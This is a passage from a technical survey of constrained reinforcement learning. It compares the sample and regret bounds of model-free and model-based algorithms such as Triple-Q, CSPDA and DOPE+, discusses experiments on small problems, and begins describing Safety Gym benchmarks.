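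The margin is easier to obtain than the policy, because the agent can estimate it by running the baseline. Liu and colleagues suggest running it until the estimated margin is at least three times its error, and then using a cautious value that is at least half the true margin. For $H=10$, $d=1$ and $10^8$ later episodes at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 36 episodes, which appears to be far too few. According to the formula, the error in the expected total is about 0.25 by then. But if a policy yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its total has a standard deviation of 3, so the average over 36 episodes has a standard error of 0.5. A bound that allows for totals anywhere between 0 and 10 gives about 18,000 episodes. That is still short compared with the baseline phases in the table, but stopping after 36 episodes could easily lead to an overestimate of the margin.

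Overestimating the margin $d$ affects different algorithms differently. In OptPess-LP, the penalty on utility doesn't depend on $d$, so the agent stays safe as long as the baseline is safe. But the agent leaves the baseline only once the baseline's penalised utility exceeds $b+d/2$. If the true margin is 1 and the designer enters 3, this threshold is $b+1.5$, which the baseline can't reach, so the agent runs the baseline forever and never learns. A smaller overestimate delays the switch and makes the reward bonus too small, so the agent may settle for a worse policy.

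DOPE fixes the length of the baseline phase in advance, in proportion to $1/d^2$. Entering $d = 3$ when the correct value is 1 makes the phase nine times too short. The linear programme may then have no solution when the agent first needs one, and the published algorithm does not specify what to do in that case. An implementation should return to the baseline policy whenever planning fails.

Overestimating $d$ can directly cause violations in algorithms that use it to decide how often to deviate from the baseline, such as the one by Zuo and Stradi. Suppose $b=0.6$, a candidate policy has a utility of 0.4, and the designer believes the baseline's margin is 0.4. The rule then plays the baseline a third of the time. If the margin is really 0.1, the expected utility is $\tfrac23\times0.4+\tfrac13\times0.7=0.5$, which is 0.1 below the threshold.

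If the baseline is unsafe, none of the guarantees hold. OptPess-LP would probably never switch to another policy, and DOPE would run the baseline for the whole initial phase. A shortfall of 0.1 per episode would add up to a total violation of 2 million over the 20 million episodes in the table. Checking the baseline's average utility in the agent's own data would prevent most of this violation, because with ten-step episodes, a few hundred episodes are enough to refute a claimed margin of 1 when the baseline actually falls short.

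## Model-free guarantees compared with model-based ones

Nearly every algorithm described so far estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimate. A constraint makes this estimated model more useful, because the planner has to evaluate reward and utility for many policies at many values of $\lambda$. According to Chi and colleagues, one advantage of a learned model is that it can be reused for new tasks without going back to the data. Each new $\lambda$ is in effect a new task, with reward $r+\lambda u$.

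A model-free learner stores values instead, and these depend on what the agent will do later. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the first action always leads to the choice in the one-step example. While $\lambda$ is below 0.8, the agent takes the risky action at the second step, so the first action is worth a reward of 1 and a utility of 0. Once $\lambda$ rises above 0.8, the correct values are 0.2 and 1. If the stored values are averages over 1,000 visits, moving them halfway to the new values takes another 1,000 visits, and by then $\lambda$ may have changed again. A planner with a model computes the new values in one backward pass.

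A model can take much more memory than a table of action values. With $S=1{,}000$, $A=10$, $H=100$ and transition probabilities that depend on the step, the full transition table has $10^9$ entries, while a table of action values has $10^6$. At four bytes per entry, the transition table takes 4 gigabytes and the action-value table takes 4 megabytes, or 8 megabytes with a second table for utility.

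This is the worst case for the model, though. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the model needs only $S^2A=10^7$ entries, while the value tables stay the same size. A program can also save memory by storing only the transitions that have occurred. After 10,000 episodes the agent has seen at most a million, so the counts take no more space than the values.

### Triple-Q

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, deal with the moving target by changing $\lambda$ only occasionally. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, learns online without a simulator. It maintains a table $Q$ of estimated future reward, a table $C$ of estimated future utility, and a number $Z$ that tracks the accumulated shortfall in utility. In state $s$ at step $h$, the agent takes the action that maximises

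$$Q_h(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}\,C_h(s,a),$$

so $Z/\eta$ serves as the multiplier $\lambda$.

After the agent moves to $s'$ and picks its next action $a'$, the algorithm updates the entry for the previous step:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\big(r_h(s,a)+Q_{h+1}(s',a')+\text{bonus}\big).$$

It updates $C$ in the same way. Ordinary Q-learning would use the largest entry for $s'$ instead of the entry for $a'$. In the one-step example, the largest reward and the largest utility are each 1, but no action gives both. Maximising each table separately would therefore give the values of two different policies, neither of which the agent follows.

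The algorithm divides the $K$ episodes into frames of $K^{3/5}$ episodes. For $K=100{,}000$, that makes 100 frames of 1,000 episodes. $Z$ stays fixed within a frame, and at the end it changes to

$$Z\leftarrow\big[Z+b+\Delta-\bar C\big]_+,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average estimated utility over the frame and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. The algorithm then resets its visit counts. This makes the learning rate $\alpha$ large again, so the tables can adapt to the new multiplier.

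Regret is of order

$$\frac{H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}}{\zeta},$$

and the summed violation is zero once $K$ is large enough. The exponent 4/5 reflects a compromise between adjusting $\lambda$ quickly and leaving the tables time to catch up. Suppose that a frame has $K^\alpha$ episodes and that $\eta$ is $K^c$, with a learning rate to match. The main errors then grow as follows:

- $\lambda$ moves in steps of about $1/\eta$ and can't settle more precisely than that, which costs about $K^{1-c}$ over the whole run.
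- Estimation errors are about $\sqrt{K^{\alpha+c}}$ per frame. Over $K^{1-\alpha}$ frames they add up to $K^{1-\alpha/2+c/2}$.
- For $\lambda$ to reach the price it needs, $Z$ must grow to order $\eta$. Each unit of $Z$ represents an average shortfall of 1 over a whole frame, so the summed violation can reach $K^{\alpha+c}$.

All three equal $K^{4/5}$ when $\alpha=3/5$ and $c=1/5$. A margin $\Delta$ of order $K^{-1/5}$ produces surpluses that also total $K^{4/5}$, which is enough to cancel the violation.

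Triple-Q needs very little computation or prior knowledge. It makes 20 table updates in a ten-step episode, whereas OptCMDP solves a linear programme. The user must supply $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$, but not $\zeta$ or a safe policy.

The guarantee, however, applies only to extremely long runs, because the theorem requires the prescribed margin $\Delta$ to be at most $\zeta/2$. With $S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $\zeta=2$, this takes $3\times10^{24}$ episodes, or about $10^{56}$ with the logarithms included. At $K=100{,}000$, the margin is 8,000 before logarithmic factors, although no episode can yield more than 10 units of utility. $Z$ would rise by about 8,000 per frame, and reward would soon have almost no effect on the agent's choices. Practical use therefore requires a much smaller margin, to which the theorem does not apply.

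Accuracy also improves slowly, since halving the average loss takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with four times at a rate of $\sqrt K$. Triple-Q always takes the maximising action, so in the one-step example it can only switch between the risky and the safe action. Its positive-part violation therefore keeps growing even when its summed violation is zero.

The exponent 4/5 isn't a limit on model-free learning in general. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had earlier reached a regret of order $T^{1/2+x}$ and a violation of order $T^{1-x/2}$ over $T$ steps, for any $x$ between 0 and 1/2. Both exponents are 5/6 at $x=1/3$. The later *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) claims the optimal regret rate in its title.

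### CSPDA and the units of its rate

With a simulator, model-free methods come much closer to the best model-based rate. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) presents the conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm (CSPDA), which works directly on the linear programme over occupancy measures.

It stores an estimated occupancy $q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and a multiplier $v(s)$ for the programme's flow condition at each state. The $v(s)$ act as state values. Each round has four steps.

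1. Draw a pair $(s,a)$, usually in proportion to $q$ but sometimes uniformly at random.
2. Request one next state $s'$ from the simulator and compute $r+\lambda\,(u-(1-\gamma)b)+\gamma v(s')-v(s)$.
3. Use this number to adjust $q(s,a)$, then rescale $q$ so that it sums to 1.
4. Adjust $\lambda$ against the surplus in utility, and $v$ against the imbalance in flow.

Each adjustment is very noisy because it uses a single sample. But the adjustments are correct on average, and the noise largely cancels over many rounds. At the end, the algorithm averages $q$ over all rounds and computes a policy from the average. It uses each sample once and then discards it. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores about 11,000 numbers plus their running averages, while a full model has up to $10^7$ entries.

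The averaged $q$ satisfies the flow conditions only approximately, so it isn't exactly the occupancy measure of any policy. The policy computed from $q$ visits states with slightly different frequencies from those in $q$, and so collects slightly different utility. CSPDA tightens the threshold enough to cover both this difference and the error in utility.

The resulting zero violation holds only on average over runs of the algorithm, so a single run may return a policy that misses the threshold. The strict guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues is stronger because each run returns a feasible policy with high probability.

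Bai and colleagues state a rate of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

for one constraint. This can't be compared directly with the model-based rate. With $S=100$, $A=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=1$, the formula gives $10^5$ samples, while the lower bound for strict feasibility gives $10^8$. CSPDA would seem to need a thousand times fewer samples than any algorithm can manage.

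The explanation is that the paper multiplies all totals by $1-\gamma$, so they run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 1 on the usual scale is an error of 0.1 on this one, and a margin of 1 is also 0.1. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ with $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ gives

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\big((1-\gamma)\varepsilon\big)^2\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)^2}=\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

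This is $10^9$ samples in the example. The best model-based rate scales with $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the power 5 instead of 6, so CSPDA needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples, a factor of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues convert CSPDA's rate to one with an exponent of 4 on $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their conversion appears to rescale $\varepsilon$ but leave $\zeta$ in the smaller units. Rescaling both gives an exponent of 6 again, which makes the gap to the model-based relaxed rate a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$, or 1,000 in the example. Part of this gap arises because CSPDA's rate depends on $\zeta$ even when small violations are acceptable.

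Two later papers extend the method. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) allows goals that aren't simple totals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm* (2022) applies the tightened threshold to large state spaces, where a formula with adjustable parameters represents the policy. Strong duality can fail for such policies, so the paper's proof has to separately bound how much the tightening reduces the reward.

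### Large state spaces with known features

Value tables also become too large when there are billions of states. If the environment is linear in $m$ known features, a learner can avoid both tables and a transition model. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the features of a pair. For any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state then has the form

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\phi(s,a)^{\top}w,$$

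where $w$ is a list of $m$ numbers. The learner can estimate $w$ by regression on observed next states, without estimating a single transition probability.

A method that uses a linear model can still be model-based. Wei, Liu and Ying class OPDOP, the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, as model-based because it learns the linear transition probabilities and uses them to evaluate policies. This fits the definition used here, even though a linear model can be far smaller than a full table. OPDOP does resemble a model-free policy method, since it improves its policy gradually using estimated values. Ding and colleagues also give a version for problems with finitely many states, whose regret and summed violation are both of order $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}$. According to Wei, Liu and Ying, OPDOP also needs $\zeta$ as an input.

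Ghosh and colleagues developed model-free methods for linear problems. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their rates. The earlier method has regret and summed violation of order $\sqrt{m^3K}$ times a power of $H$. A variant with zero summed violation has a regret bound larger by a factor of $H$. The later method achieves the order $\sqrt{m^3K}$ for positive-part violation too, without needing a known safe policy.

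These results already match the model-based dependence on $K$, but Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, describe the later method, which has the stronger guarantee, as computationally inefficient. Kitamura and colleagues report a running time of order $K^H$, probably for the same method. That running time is impractical even for short episodes.

Yu, Wei and Lee's model-free algorithm achieves $\sqrt K$ for both regret and positive-part violation, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of states. The reward and the utility may change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the agent sees both functions in full after each episode. The algorithm doesn't need a strictly feasible policy, and $\zeta$ doesn't appear in its bounds.

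The benchmark is the best policy that meets the constraint in every episode. If it had to meet the constraint only on average over the run, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than $K$.

The difficulty was keeping the regression reliable while $\lambda$ and the policy change. As in the simulator setting, the learner computes its values from the same data it uses for estimation, so the proof must cover every value function the algorithm could produce, up to rounding. The bound includes the logarithm of the number of these rounded functions.

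An earlier algorithm from the same group mixed a little uniform randomness into the policy before each update. Without it, a term in the analysis of $\lambda$ becomes unbounded if the policy almost never takes an action that a safe policy would take. But mixing also makes the possible policies more complicated, which increases the number of value functions to cover. The best rate the group could prove was $K^{3/4}$.

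The new algorithm drops the mixing and instead adds a term that restrains $\lambda$ directly. In principle, $\lambda$ could still grow exponentially with $K$, which would make the logarithm in the bound of order $m^2K$ and the bound useless. Yu, Wei and Lee cap $\lambda$ at a power of $K$ and show that the cap doesn't affect the result, so the logarithm is of order $m^2\log K$. At a million episodes, this replaces the factor $K$ of 1,000,000 with a factor $\log K$ of about 14.

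### Features that the agent must learn

This approach still requires known features. Zhou and colleagues study low-rank problems, where the transition probabilities have the same linear form but the features are unknown. Their learner has a finite list of candidate models and picks the one that makes the observed transitions most likely. The method is therefore model-based, although the model is compact.

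To learn good features, the agent has to try actions that its current policy would avoid, so in round $k$ it acts at random with probability $k^{-p}$. For the policy it would return, which leaves out the random actions, the bounds on regret and summed violation are of order $K^{1/2+p}$. Taking the random actions adds an amount of order $K^{1-p}$.

With $p=0$, the bound for the returned policies is $\sqrt K$, but the agent never stops acting at random, so the loss during training can grow in proportion to $K$. Setting $p=1/4$ balances the two terms and gives a bound of $K^{3/4}$ for the behaviour during training. After $10^8$ rounds, $\sqrt K$ is 10,000 and $K^{3/4}$ is 1 million. For positive-part violation, the balanced rate is $K^{7/8}$, which is 10 million after the same number of rounds.

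Even the rates for executed behaviour omit some of what happens while the agent collects its samples. In each round the agent needs a state that its current policy would visit, so it restarts and follows the policy for a random number of steps. Including three further transitions, a round takes about 13 steps at $\gamma=0.9$. If those steps take place on a real machine, the bounds understate the harm.

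### The rates side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "Same order" means that the bound on violation grows like the bound on regret.

| Method | Type | Access | Samples or regret | Violation | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model with a loop over $\lambda$ | Model-based | Simulator | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples | None, with high probability | $\zeta$ or an estimate |
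| CSPDA | Model-free | Simulator | $SA/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples | None, on average over runs | $\zeta$ |
| OptCMDP | Model-based | Online | $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$ | Positive-part, same order | Nothing about safety |
| OPDOP | Model-based | Online | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | Summed, same order | $\zeta$ |
| Triple-Q | Model-free | Online | $H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}/\zeta$ | Summed, zero for large $K$ | $K$ |
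| Ghosh and colleagues, earlier method | Model-free | Online | $\sqrt{m^3K}$ times a power of $H$ | Summed, same order | Features |
| Ghosh and colleagues, later method | Model-free | Online | $\sqrt{m^3K}$ times a power of $H$ | Positive-part, same order | Features |
| Adversarial linear method | Model-free | Online, functions revealed | $\sqrt K$ | Positive-part, same order | Features |
| Low-rank method, as executed | Model-based | Online with resets | $K^{3/4}$ | Summed, same order | Candidate models |

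Bai and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, convert many of these rates into sample counts for a discounted problem. After this conversion, Triple-Q needs a number of samples proportional to $(SA)^{2.5}/\varepsilon^5$. With a thousand state-action pairs, $(SA)^{2.5}$ is about 32 million, whereas CSPDA's rate contains only the factor $SA=1{,}000$. Their entry for Triple-Q also has $\zeta^2$ in the denominator, which seems to be a mistake, because solving Triple-Q's regret bound for the number of episodes gives $\zeta^5$ in the denominator. The requirement therefore rises even faster when few policies are safe.

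### Is model-free learning inherently worse?

The model-based method has the smaller upper bound in every finite-state comparison in the table. But a larger upper bound may only mean that nobody has found a better algorithm or a better proof.

Such a gap can be misleading, as unconstrained learning shows. Chi and colleagues report that, with a simulator, plain Q-learning needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the best model-based rate. Plain Q-learning needs that many samples, up to logarithmic factors, even on a problem with only four states and two actions, so the exponent of 4 isn't an artefact of the proof.

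This happens because Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so its average is 0.5 instead of 0. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same update rule attains the optimal rate.

Chi and colleagues point to a model-free method, Q-learning with variance reduction, that also achieves the optimal rate with several actions, for errors $\varepsilon$ of up to 1. Roughly, it estimates the effect of the transitions accurately for one reference set of values, and then only has to learn small corrections. The lower bound for plain Q-learning therefore does not apply to all model-free methods.

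CSPDA's gap probably has a similar origin. The algorithm adapts an unconstrained method by Wang (2020), for which Bai and colleagues list a rate of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, already worse than the unconstrained optimum by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Strict feasibility requires an accuracy of about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Substituting this accuracy into Wang's rate gives $SA/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which is exactly CSPDA's rate, and the same substitution in the optimal unconstrained rate gives the model-based one. On this reading, the constraint increases both rates by the same factor, and CSPDA's disadvantage comes from Wang's method.

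A better unconstrained routine might then close the gap, but it has to work for every $\lambda$ the algorithm tries. Collecting fresh samples for each $\lambda$ would multiply the number of samples by the number of rounds. Reusing the samples means storing them all, as Liu, Yang and Vaswani do for linear problems.

Wei, Liu and Ying left open in 2021 how low the regret of a model-free algorithm can be in online learning. None of the works discussed here proves a lower bound that holds for model-free algorithms in CMDPs but not for model-based ones. The lower bounds for strict feasibility apply to both. Model-free methods reach $\sqrt K$ regret in the linear setting, which is evidence against the idea that model-free methods must have a worse dependence on $K$.

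Proving a separation between model-free and model-based algorithms would first require a precise definition of "model-free". An algorithm that is allowed to store every transition can rebuild the estimated model at any time, so it can do anything a model-based algorithm can. Only a limit on memory or computation could separate the two. For the example with 1,000 states, such a proof would have to show that a learner that can store a few million numbers needs more episodes than one that can store a billion.

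## Experiments on small problems with known answers

Unlike a worst-case bound, a simulation shows how many episodes an algorithm needs on one particular problem, with all the constants included.

On a small problem, the experimenter also knows the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't. The experimenter can therefore compute the best feasible policy with a linear programme, and the exact expected reward and utility of every policy the learner plays with a backward pass. On a real machine these expected values are hard to measure, because the learner may play each policy for only one episode. For example, if a policy's expected utility equals the threshold and its episode totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its violation is zero, but adding up the shortfalls in the observed totals would record about 0.4 per episode.

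### Ordinary and regularised primal-dual learning

Müller and colleagues compared their regularised primal-dual algorithm with Efroni and colleagues' unregularised version. The test problem had five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They drew the rewards, the transition probabilities and the threshold at random. The utility of each action was one minus its reward, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They made reward and utility conflict because when the two are drawn independently, the constraint is usually easy to satisfy and the oscillation doesn't appear.

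The design is difficult for primal-dual methods. At $\lambda=1$, the combined reward $r+\lambda u$ is close to 1 for every action, so all policies look almost equally good. Raising $\lambda$ from slightly below 1 to slightly above it switches the best policy from one that favors reward to one that favors utility.

Müller and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on each of six settings, with 4,000 episodes per run. The ordinary algorithm's settings were six step sizes. The regularised algorithm's were three step sizes, each combined with a regularisation weight $\tau$ of 0.01 or 0.02. They reported the setting that did best in hindsight, which probably flatters both algorithms.

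The ordinary algorithm kept swinging between safe and unsafe policies, so its positive-part violation kept growing. With regularisation, the swings faded and positive-part violation grew more slowly. But the ordinary algorithm did better on ordinary regret and summed violation, because its good and bad episodes cancelled out. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in two dual algorithms.

Regularisation probably didn't completely remove the violation. As in the one-step example, a fixed $\tau$ leaves the learner short of the threshold by $\tau\lambda$. The correct multiplier $\lambda$ should be near 1 in this problem, so the shortfall would be about 0.01 or 0.02 per episode, which adds up to 40 or 80 over 4,000 episodes.

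The problem was also easy to explore. The random transitions can lead to any state, so the agent visits each state roughly 800 times at every step of the episode after the first, whatever actions it takes. The experiment therefore gives much more evidence about oscillation than about exploration.

### Safe baselines on a three-state problem

In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested DOPE+ against DOPE on a problem adapted from Zheng and Ratliff. An agent moves around a ring of three states and either works or rests at each step. Resting gives a utility of 1 and no reward, while working gives no utility and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the state. The agent moves to the next state with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it rests. An episode has 30 steps, and the agent must rest for at least 12 of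 them in expectation.

The best policy always works in the two better-paid states and works a quarter of the time in the worst-paid state, apart from small effects at the start and end of an episode. It earns about 13 per episode, while working 60% of the time in every state earns 12. Working half the time in every state earns 10 and leaves a margin of 3. The baselines in the experiment were random policies with at least this margin, so learning could probably gain about 3 units per episode.

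The experiment covered 200,000 episodes and five runs. DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. However, Yu and colleagues leave out the baseline phase, plotting regret only from the point where the linear programme first has a solution. They don't report how long that phase lasted, so we can't tell how many episodes either algorithm needed before it beat its baseline.

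The proofs give a rough estimate of the length of the baseline phase. On this problem, the leading term is 54,000 episodes for DOPE+ and 1.6 million, or eight times the length of the run, for DOPE. At a loss of 3 per episode, 54,000 baseline episodes would add about 160,000 to the regret.

A safer baseline might reduce the loss even if it earned less. An agent that always rests earns nothing but has a margin of 18, which cuts the leading term for DOPE+ to 1,500 episodes. The loss during that phase would then be about 20,000.

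For OptPess-LP, the corresponding term is 14.6 million episodes. Liu and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs, and the main text of their paper contains no experiments. The baseline phase may in fact be far shorter than the bound, but they report no observed length to compare with it.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage of DOPE+ comes from its theory. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the leading term of the DOPE+ penalty on utility is about $712/\sqrt N$ here. The DOPE penalty is about $755/\sqrt N$ using the formula as Yu and colleagues write it, or $975/\sqrt N$ with their correction. The differences are modest, and the published DOPE+ penalty has further terms that are much larger than any of them.

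### Choosing among controllers

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, tested a contextual bandit algorithm on two simulated control tasks. Before each episode, the agent observes the conditions and picks one of several ready-made controllers, which then runs until the episode ends. The choice doesn't affect the conditions in the next episode, so the problem is equivalent to a CMDP with a single step, and the agent doesn't learn a transition model.

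In the first task, a quadrotor drone must rise to 1 metre. The agent sees the drone's starting state and payload, drawn from 600 cases, and picks one of six controllers. Fast controllers track the target well but overshoot it. The agent minimises tracking error while keeping the average overshoot within 1.75 cm. In the second task, the agent sees the weather forecast for one of 180 days and picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building. It minimises energy use while keeping discomfort within 10 kelvin-hours a day, where one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range. In both tasks, any excess over the limit counts as a shortfall in utility.

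The algorithm estimates each controller's loss and cost by regression, then scores the controller by adding its loss to $\lambda$ times its cost. It usually picks the controller with the best score and tries others less often the worse they score. Unlike a primal-dual method, it chooses $\lambda$ by searching in each episode for the smallest value at which the estimated average cost meets the limit. This calculation doesn't include past surpluses, so they can't offset later violations.

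Pandit and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method and with a method by Sarkar and Sinha that tracks accumulated violation in a queue. They averaged results over ten runs, each with 200,000 episodes for the quadrotor and 50,000 for the building. Regret here includes only the positive terms.

| | Final regret on the quadrotor |
|---|---|
| Multiplier computed afresh | 57 |
| Primal-dual method | 94 |
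| Queue method | 88 |

Across the two tasks, the new method's positive-part violation was 6 to 9 times lower than the other methods'. On the building task, it also had the lowest regret from about episode 7,000 onwards.

The differences in regret are small compared with the total loss. The best feasible policy has an average loss of 0.1245 on the quadrotor, or about 24,900 over the whole run. A regret of 57 adds 0.2% to that, and a regret of 94 adds 0.4%. The violation results matter more. In the rival methods, $\lambda$ started at zero and took about 10,000 episodes to settle on the quadrotor, and more than half of their violation occurred during that time. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. Even after settling, the rival methods' policies crossed the limit about four times as often as the new method's on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building.

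Pandit and colleagues also varied the limit on overshoot to test how learning depends on the margin $\zeta$. The safest choice of controllers overshoots by about 0.44 cm on average, so a limit of 2 cm leaves a margin of 1.56 cm and a limit of 0.5 cm leaves only 0.06 cm. Over 20,000 episodes and five runs, regret was 2 at the looser limit and 104 at the tighter one. The direction of this change agrees with the theory, but part of the difference arises because the constraint barely binds at 2 cm. The optimal multiplier rose from 0.11 at the looser limit to 6.04 at the tighter one. The general bound of $1/\zeta$ is about 350 at the tighter limit, almost 60 times the optimal multiplier.

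Another test capped $\lambda$ at 0.1, below its optimal value on both tasks. With this cap, discomfort in the building stayed near 29 kelvin-hours, almost three times the limit. With caps of 5, 10 and 100, costs settled close to the limit on both tasks. A designer can therefore set the cap high, but a cap that is too low makes the constraint ineffective.

The comparison is useful evidence against multipliers that respond slowly to past violations. It doesn't test planning over several steps, and the agent had the advantage of knowing how often each starting case occurs. The limit applied to the average over cases, so the drone could regularly overshoot by more than the limit with a particular payload.

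### Proved and observed episode counts

All three tests ran for far fewer episodes than the theory behind the algorithms requires.

For a run of $K$ episodes, the theorem of Müller and colleagues prescribes $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ and a step size of $\eta=\zeta K^{-5/7}/H^2$. Regularisation takes about $1/(\eta\tau)$ episodes to damp the swings, which here means

$$\frac{1}{\eta\tau}=\frac{H^2K^{6/7}}{\zeta}.$$

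This damping time is shorter than the run only if $K$ exceeds $(H^2/\zeta)^7$. With $H=5$ and an assumed margin of $\zeta=1$, the threshold is 6 billion episodes, or 48 million if the margin is 2. The settings used in the experiment shorten the damping time to between 250 and 2,000 episodes. Müller and colleagues say that with the theoretical settings they would need many episodes to see a benefit.

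The problem for DOPE+ is one term in its penalty, $10^4H^2S^2L^2/N$, where $L$ is a logarithm equal to about 22 here. After 200,000 visits to a state-action pair, this term alone subtracts nearly 200,000 units of utility per step, although a step can yield only one unit. The baseline would need to run for more than 2 trillion episodes before its penalised utility met the threshold. Yu and colleagues ran the experiment on a laptop processor, so they almost certainly used a much smaller penalty, but they don't mention one in their description of the set-up.

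For the quadrotor, the bound of Pandit and colleagues on regret over 200,000 episodes is about 380,000 at 95% confidence, even if the regression makes no errors. The loss in each episode lies between 0 and 1, so no algorithm could lose more than 200,000 in total. The guaranteed average regret would fall to the level the algorithm achieved in the experiment only after 9 trillion episodes.

| Test | Episodes run | Episodes from the theory | What they would achieve |
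|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual | 4,000 | 6 billion, if $\zeta=1$ | Swings fade within the run |
| DOPE+ | 200,000 | Over 2 trillion | Baseline meets the penalised constraint |
| Controller selection, quadrotor | 200,000 | 9 trillion | Average regret as low as observed |

Experimenters change the algorithm to get results in a reasonable time, so the theorem no longer covers what they run. Müller and colleagues used an exploration bonus of $0.08/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. The theoretical bonus, with its constants set to 1, is about 300 times larger. If future utility varies across next states with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the typical estimation error is $0.2/\sqrt n$, more than twice the bonus they used. The estimates are then often not optimistic, although the proof requires them to be.

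With a safe-baseline method, shrinking the penalty could cause violations, so the evidence for safety has to come from the runs. Five runs are too few. A method with a 45% chance of violating the constraint at some point in a run would still complete five runs without a violation about 5% of the time. At the confidence setting that Yu and colleagues used, the theorem for DOPE+ guarantees an 86% probability of a run without violations, and five such runs can't confirm even that.

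In each of these tests, the people who designed the new algorithm also chose the problem, the competing algorithms and the range of settings. Pandit and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by tuning all three methods on separate random seeds before the final runs. Müller and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each algorithm but chose the best settings from the runs they reported. They also plotted results for only one random environment, although they say the oscillations appeared with other seeds and problem sizes.

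## Benchmarks of neural network agents with learned world models

Researchers compare algorithms with one another on shared simulated tasks because nobody can compute the best feasible policy for, say, a robot that steers by camera images. On a small problem, an experimenter can compute that policy and measure regret against it. Neural networks replace the tables of values and transition probabilities used on small problems.

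### Tasks, costs and scores

Many of these tasks come from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and includes several constrained algorithms as baselines. Its developers no longer maintain it, but a newer benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes all its tasks.

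A simulated robot must reach a marked place (Goal), push a box to a marked place (Push), or press a button while obstacles move around it (Button). The robot can be a simple Point, a Car, or a legged Doggo or Ant. It receives either camera images or a list of sensor readings. A task's name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty, so PointGoal2 is PointGoal1 with more obstacles.

In the usual set-up, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the total cost per episode may average at most 25. If each step's utility is one minus its cost, the threshold $b$ is 975. The results below are given as costs, as published.

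*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses three scores from the original benchmark. The first two are the average total reward (the return) and the average total cost over ten episodes, run with the current policy and no further learning. The third, the cost rate, is the average cost per step over all of training. All three are averages, so a cost of 250 in one episode and zero in nine others counts as 25. The cost rate is therefore closer to summed violation than to positive-part violation.

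### Baselines without a model

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, collects a batch of episodes and estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then takes the most rewarding step that keeps the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one. If no such step exists, it takes one that reduces cost. The predictions are accurate only near the old policy, so the constraint holds only approximately.

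Lagrangian PPO (PPO-Lag) applies the primal-dual loop to proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. It tends to oscillate, as in the one-step example. One variant, based on industrial controllers, makes the Lagrange multiplier also depend on the current constraint violation and how fast it is changing. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) states that this solves the oscillation near the threshold.

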